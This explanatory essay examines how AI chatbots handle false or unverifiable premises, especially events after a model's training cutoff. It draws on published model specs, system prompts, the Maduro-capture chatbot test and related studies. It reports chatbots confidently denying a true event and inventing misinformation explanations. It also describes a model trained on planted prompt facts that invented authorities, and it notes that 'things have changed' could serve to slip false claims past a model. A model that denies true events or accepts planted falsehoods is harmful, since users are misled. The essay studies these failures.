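OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has become more specific about doubtful premises. Mowshowitz's outline of the February 2025 version, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Express uncertainty" and asking clarifying questions as guidelines, the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec, which context alone can override. The October version (OpenAI, 2025) recommended clarifying questions to avoid misreading a user's goals and expressions of uncertainty to limit the harm from factual errors.

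According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on August 18, 2026 clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". The phrase usefully distinguishes a premise the evidence contradicts from one it merely fails to support.

OpenAI published another version of its Model Spec on October 29, built around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The new version also has a section on memories and other context. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that when something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, the model should state its assumption or ask about it instead of deciding silently. In one example, an agent that normally pays bills automatically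 asks before paying one whose bank details have changed, because the new details may be correct but a wrong guess would do far more harm than asking.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, adds that the model should cover the possible readings of an ambiguous request if it can, and ask for clarification when needed. He also criticizes many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which teach little about difficult cases. The bill example is arguably one of these, since most people would want the agent to ask. It is much less obvious whether a model should interrupt someone over a 16% chance that a retraction never happened. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the behavior the Spec describes.

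Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, the models should be calibrated and open about their own confidence, volunteer relevant information by default, and avoid needless caveats. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action.

The constitution also makes an exception for answers given within a framework whose presumption is clear from context, such as explaining what a religious teaching means to believers without endorsing it. That exception wouldn't cover silently accepting the zinc retraction, because the user would take the answer as a sincere account of what a journal did. A conditional answer comes closer to meeting the standard because it makes the presumption explicit.

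Because waiting for an answer can delay a long task, the constitution says Claude should look for ways to ask a person clarifying questions without stopping all work, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. A model compiling a review of cold remedies could keep the zinc trial in, mark its status as unconfirmed, and ask the user about it while working on the other trials.

### When hedges become boilerplate

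One objection is that if a model expresses doubt equally often about sound questions and false-premise questions, the doubt carries no information, and users may learn to ignore it, as many students did with unreliable alarms. Even informative doubt can mislead users. In the study by DeVerna and colleagues, an "unsure" verdict sometimes raised belief in false headlines.

Training can remove useful hedges along with empty ones. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined the kind of data developers use to train models, which records which of two answers people prefer. They found that people were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty, so a model trained to please them would learn to sound certain.

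A good reply to the objection is that the flag should name the doubtful claim and give the user a way to check it. "I can make mistakes, so please verify important information" fits any answer to any question. The following would make sense only as an answer to someone asking about this retraction:

"I remember this trial but not a retraction, though I could have missed one. The journal's page for the paper should show any retraction notice and the reason for it. Did you see one there?"

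This reply combines a statement of what the model recalls, a conditional answer with no invented details, and a clarifying question. It takes a few seconds to read, and a user who already has the notice can dismiss the doubt immediately. Clayton and colleagues' experiment with headlines also supports using specific warnings rather than general ones.

Specific wording only partly solves the problem. A model could learn to write "I don't recall a retraction" whenever someone mentions one, even for trials it knows nothing about, and the phrase would become boilerplate. Any check the model suggests must be real, because inventing a link to a retraction database adds another error. The model should also revise its flag when it gets new evidence. If the user replies that the notice is on the journal's page and pastes in its text, the model should drop its doubt and use the notice to explain the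 retraction.

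## Premises about events after the training data ends

If the journal retracted the zinc trial last month, a model whose training data ended six months ago can't recall the retraction. Its memory has almost no coverage of events after its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or no information. By the coverage formula, failing to recall such an event barely changes the odds that it happened.

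The zinc question doesn't say when the retraction took place, so the model has to allow for dates before and after its training cutoff. Suppose it can recall 80% of retractions from before the cutoff and none from after, and a quarter of the real retractions people ask about came after. It can then recall 60% of the real retractions people ask about, and failing to recall one raises the probability that the premise is false from 13% to 27%. If the model ignored retractions after the cutoff, it would estimate that probability as 43%.

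Surprising events pose a further problem, because they look false to a model with older information. Suppose that, based on its training data, a model would put the chance that US forces capture a certain president on a given day at 1 in 10,000. If it used that figure as the chance that the premise is true, it would reject the premise. But people seldom ask why something happened unless they have heard that it did. If the capture makes people 100,000 times as likely to ask why it happened, then by Bayes' rule the odds are about 10 to 1 that it did. These numbers are invented, and a popular hoax would also make people ask. Still, a model should consider both how rare such events are and how often people ask about ones that never happened.

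### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded the country and captured its leader. It used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and also asked Perplexity, an AI search service. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces much of Wired's account.

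ChatGPT and Perplexity both denied a true premise and invented explanations for a mistake the user hadn't made. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," said Maduro was still in power, and blamed the user's supposed confusion on sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity replied that the premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records" and that any such claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

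Claude first said it had no such information, then searched the web and found the news. Marcus, a critic of language models whom Wired consulted that morning, writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Gemini also avoided the mistake. He attributes the failures to models being stuck in the past. The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a training cutoff of September 2024.

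The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disputes that explanation in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concludes that the error came from how ChatGPT decides when to search. Live searches cost money and take time, so chatbots use automated routing to choose which questions need one. The companies don't disclose how this routing works. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted fewer resources to the answer.

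The retest may be poor evidence of how the routing normally works. Marcus found that within a couple of hours of the failure, ChatGPT could answer, and he suspected that OpenAI had patched this particular problem. The later success still shows that the system could answer without a newer model, which supports the Tow Center's main point.

A model that fails to search still doesn't have to deny the premise. ChatGPT could have said that its information ended in September 2024 and that it couldn't tell whether the capture had happened. Better routing would prevent many of these errors, but using that kind of reply by default would limit the harm when routing fails.

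The Tow Center calls Perplexity's answer technically accurate because it mentioned late 2025. That seems generous, since the date applied only to the claim that Maduro was still president, not to the denial of the invasion.

The Tow Center also warns that confident denials may persuade users that somebody has manipulated them. The worry is reasonable, especially for a user who has seen only one report, because a wrong "false" verdict reduced belief in true headlines in the study by DeVerna and colleagues. Wired had called the errors "expected behavior", but the Tow Center calls them a product defect because the companies advertise up-to-date search and users can't see or control the routing.

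### Neither confirming nor denying

A developer can set the default reply in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (September 1, 2026) gives June 2026 as the end of the model's reliable knowledge. Under this prompt, Claude "neither confirms nor denies" later claims it can't verify without search. It should say when it can't know either way, and mention the cutoff only when relevant. For current matters such as who holds an office, it should give its latest information, say it may be outdated, and direct the user to web search.

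Anthropic's June prompt for Fable 5 already included the "neither confirms nor denies" wording. The Fable 5.1 prompt added that Claude should say when it can't verify a name, figure or other fact it states. Anthropic's archive of older prompts shows how its approach to events after the training data ends developed.

| Model and date | Instruction for events after the cutoff |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, October 2024 | Never call them rumors, unverified or inaccurate; discuss them as presented without confirming or denying them |
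| Claude Sonnet 3.7, February 2025 | Tell the user that it can't know either way |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Say that it can't know, and neither agree with nor deny the claim |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Search, especially for deaths, elections, appointments and major incidents |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | Neither agree nor deny, and tell the user about the web search feature |

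The earliest rule protects true premises best, but it is too strict. It barred Sonnet 3.5 from implying that a later event was unverified, even though "I can't verify that" is an accurate reply to a question about such an event. Discussing an event "as presented" could also come close to accepting it without comment.

The Sonnet 4.5 instruction best fits the Maduro question because it tells Claude to find out. It also tells Claude not to be overconfident about what search results, or a lack of them, prove. Claude's conduct in Wired's test is consistent with this instruction, but we can't tell from the test whether the instruction caused it.

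Anthropic has sometimes gone further. An unofficial capture posted by elvec1o (2026), *Claude Opus 4.7*, includes a "search first" section that it dates to April 2026. The section requires Claude to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, however confident Claude is. Another unofficial capture, Diffchecker's *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, appears to show the section in the Opus 4.8 prompt but not in the Fable 5 prompt.

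A model may have a search rule even if its published prompt doesn't include one. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about its instructions, and the response described separate blocks for web search and other tools. Anthropic doesn't publish those blocks. The published prompts also cover only Anthropic's own apps, so a company that builds a product on Claude has to supply its own search rule.

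Anthropic kept the neutral rule when it revised the Opus 5 prompt on November 9, 2026. Other companies' rules are harder to compare because, as of April, Anthropic was the only major lab that published the system prompts for its chat products (Willison 2026, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*). OpenAI's public guidance on "unsupported premises" would cover a claim about an event after the training data ends, but it doesn't show what ChatGPT's prompt contains.

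### Telling the model what happened

If a developer can predict which events after the training data ends users will ask about, it can put the facts in the prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) does this for the suspension of two of the company's own models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and suspended access three days later to comply with US export controls. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

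Opus 5's reliable knowledge ends in May, before these events. The notice says that Claude's only information about them comes from the prompt. It tells Claude to confirm the events rather than deny the suspension, and to check for newer information if it can search. Without the notice, the claim that the model was suspended would sound doubtful, because a company rarely withdraws its newest model within days of releasing it. Willison (2026) describes the notice as a way to prevent incorrect answers about the export controls.

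Anthropic told several models in their prompts that Donald Trump had won the 2024 US presidential election, although those models had a reliable cutoff of January 2025, two months after the vote. One possible reason is that people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so the training data misses most of what is written about events shortly before the cutoff. According to a summary on daily.dev, Anthropic removed the statement from the Opus 4.7 prompt, once the cutoff had reached January 2026.

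*LLMLagBench* (2025) uses questions about dated events to find where a model's knowledge drops. It found one or two such points in most models and three in Mixtral-8x22B, which supports the idea that a cutoff isn't always a single sharp date. A model should therefore also be cautious about events from the months just before its official cutoff.

A notice works only for events the developer knows about, and a model that relies on notices may also rely on false ones. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) studies this with about 10,000 invented facts, each paired with a true counterpart. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to treat facts in its prompt as its own knowledge. On some tests, it treated new facts supplied this way as true almost as often as models trained on those facts directly. In one response, the model invented supporting authorities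 and dismissed the true fact as outdated.

That response shows how someone could exploit a model's awareness of its cutoff. A model that treats its information as possibly outdated could accept almost any claim on the grounds that "things have changed". Asking the model to name the source of a supplied fact, as the Opus 5 notice does internally, at least makes a false notice easier to spot.

According to the same study, the model has no prior belief to overcome when a fact is dated after its cutoff. That may be true of the score of a future match, but Maduro's capture conflicted with the model's belief that he was in power.

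### An invented accusation

Suppose a user asks why police arrested a named local doctor last week for poisoning patients, and the story is made up. A model without a search tool can't check, and its training data wouldn't include the arrest even if it had happened. Replying "I can neither confirm nor deny that the doctor poisoned patients", as the neutral rule seems to recommend, repeats the accusation and could make it sound credible.

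The model can stay neutral about a reported arrest without repeating or developing the story. A good reply would be: "I have no information about an arrest, but it could be too recent for me to know. The police or the local court could confirm whether there was one." The model should also decline to suggest motives, since any explanation would assume the crime happened.

Wrongly accepting the accusation could badly damage an innocent person. If that harm is 40, as in the earlier medical example, the 13% base rate alone justifies a flag. Denying the arrest would also be wrong, because a patient may need to know about a real arrest.

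If the model can search, finding no reports of an event is stronger evidence against it when the event would be reported widely and quickly. Many news organizations would report the capture of a president within hours, so finding no reports after that would be strong evidence that it didn't happen. A local arrest may never reach the news, so finding no reports of one is weak evidence. Even for a major event, a search in the first few minutes could find nothing.

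### A new claim against a stable fact

Suppose a user asks, "Why did doctors announce last month that antibiotics kill cold viruses?" This question contains a claim about an event and a claim about medicine. The model can't determine from its training data whether doctors made the announcement, but it can determine that antibiotics don't kill viruses. It should correct the medical claim and leave open whether the announcement happened.

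If Claude followed Anthropic's neutral rule too literally, it might fail to reject false claims that its older knowledge can refute. A false claim can't be verified, so "claims it can't verify" might seem to cover every falsehood with a recent date. The rule makes more sense if it applies only to claims that the model's older knowledge can't settle. The Opus 4.1 prompt had a related tension, because Anthropic told the model to point out a lack of evidence for unverifiable claims, but also to neither agree with nor deny claims about events after its training data ended.

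It isn't always obvious which facts are stable. "US forces have never captured a Venezuelan president" was true for a long time, but one event could make it false. No later event can change whether a past battle took place, although new research can change what historians believe about it. A model should be firmest when a claim contradicts something no event could change, and much less firm when it only contradicts how things stood at the cutoff.

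Older knowledge often has some bearing on a new claim. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a test in which a model evaluates claims about events it doesn't know. The researchers asked the model when each of 20 events took place, whether it had reliable knowledge of it, and what it could recall. They kept the eight that the model dated after its cutoff and recalled nothing specific about.

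The final set had 240 false claims, generated by AI, and 40 true ones. The model had no basis for judging 108 of the false claims (45%). For 122 others, the study lists general knowledge as the basis. The share with no basis was highest, at 55–63%, for four events, including the 2024 Paris Olympics, and lowest, at 17%, for the 2024 World Economic Forum. The Forum had been a subject of conspiracy theories long before the cutoff.

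A model that says only "I can't know either way" often leaves out something useful. If a claim about a new meeting repeats an old conspiracy theory, the model can point that out while leaving open what happened at the meeting. But general knowledge can also mislead, as it would have about Maduro's capture, so it can justify expressing doubt about a claim more easily than denying it.

### Testing both kinds of error

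Models differed greatly in how often they declined to answer questions about real events after the cutoffs that *LLMLagBench* detected. Gemma 3-4B declined 13% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 99%. One model gave fully correct answers to only 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, and some of those 20 may have been lucky guesses or grading errors. Such a model would do better to decline nearly all questions about events after its cutoff. But a high refusal rate doesn't show that a model handles true premises well, because a reply can withhold an answer and still suggest that the event never happened.

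*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) gives a model a fictional cutoff of December 2035 and trains it on pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers to questions about invented events. If the event is dated between 2030 and 2035, the preferred answer is that the model's knowledge base has no record of it. If it is dated 2036 or later, the preferred answer is that the event is after the cutoff and the model can't answer. The dispreferred answer states that the event occurred and makes up a fact about it.

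This training usefully separates a gap in memory that carries some information from one that carries almost none. But like other one-sided training sets, these pairs penalize only accepting the premise, so a model could avoid the dispreferred answer by replying "That didn't happen" to every question about 2036. Training against ChatGPT's mistake would also require pairs about real events after the cutoff, in which denial is the dispreferred answer.

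A test could pair each real event with an equally surprising invented one, and ask about both with search turned off and then on. Without search, a good model would flag both, since it can't tell them apart. With search, it should confirm the real event and become more doubtful of the invented one, especially if the news would have spread widely. Scoring denial separately from "I can't know" would show which of ChatGPT's two failures remained.
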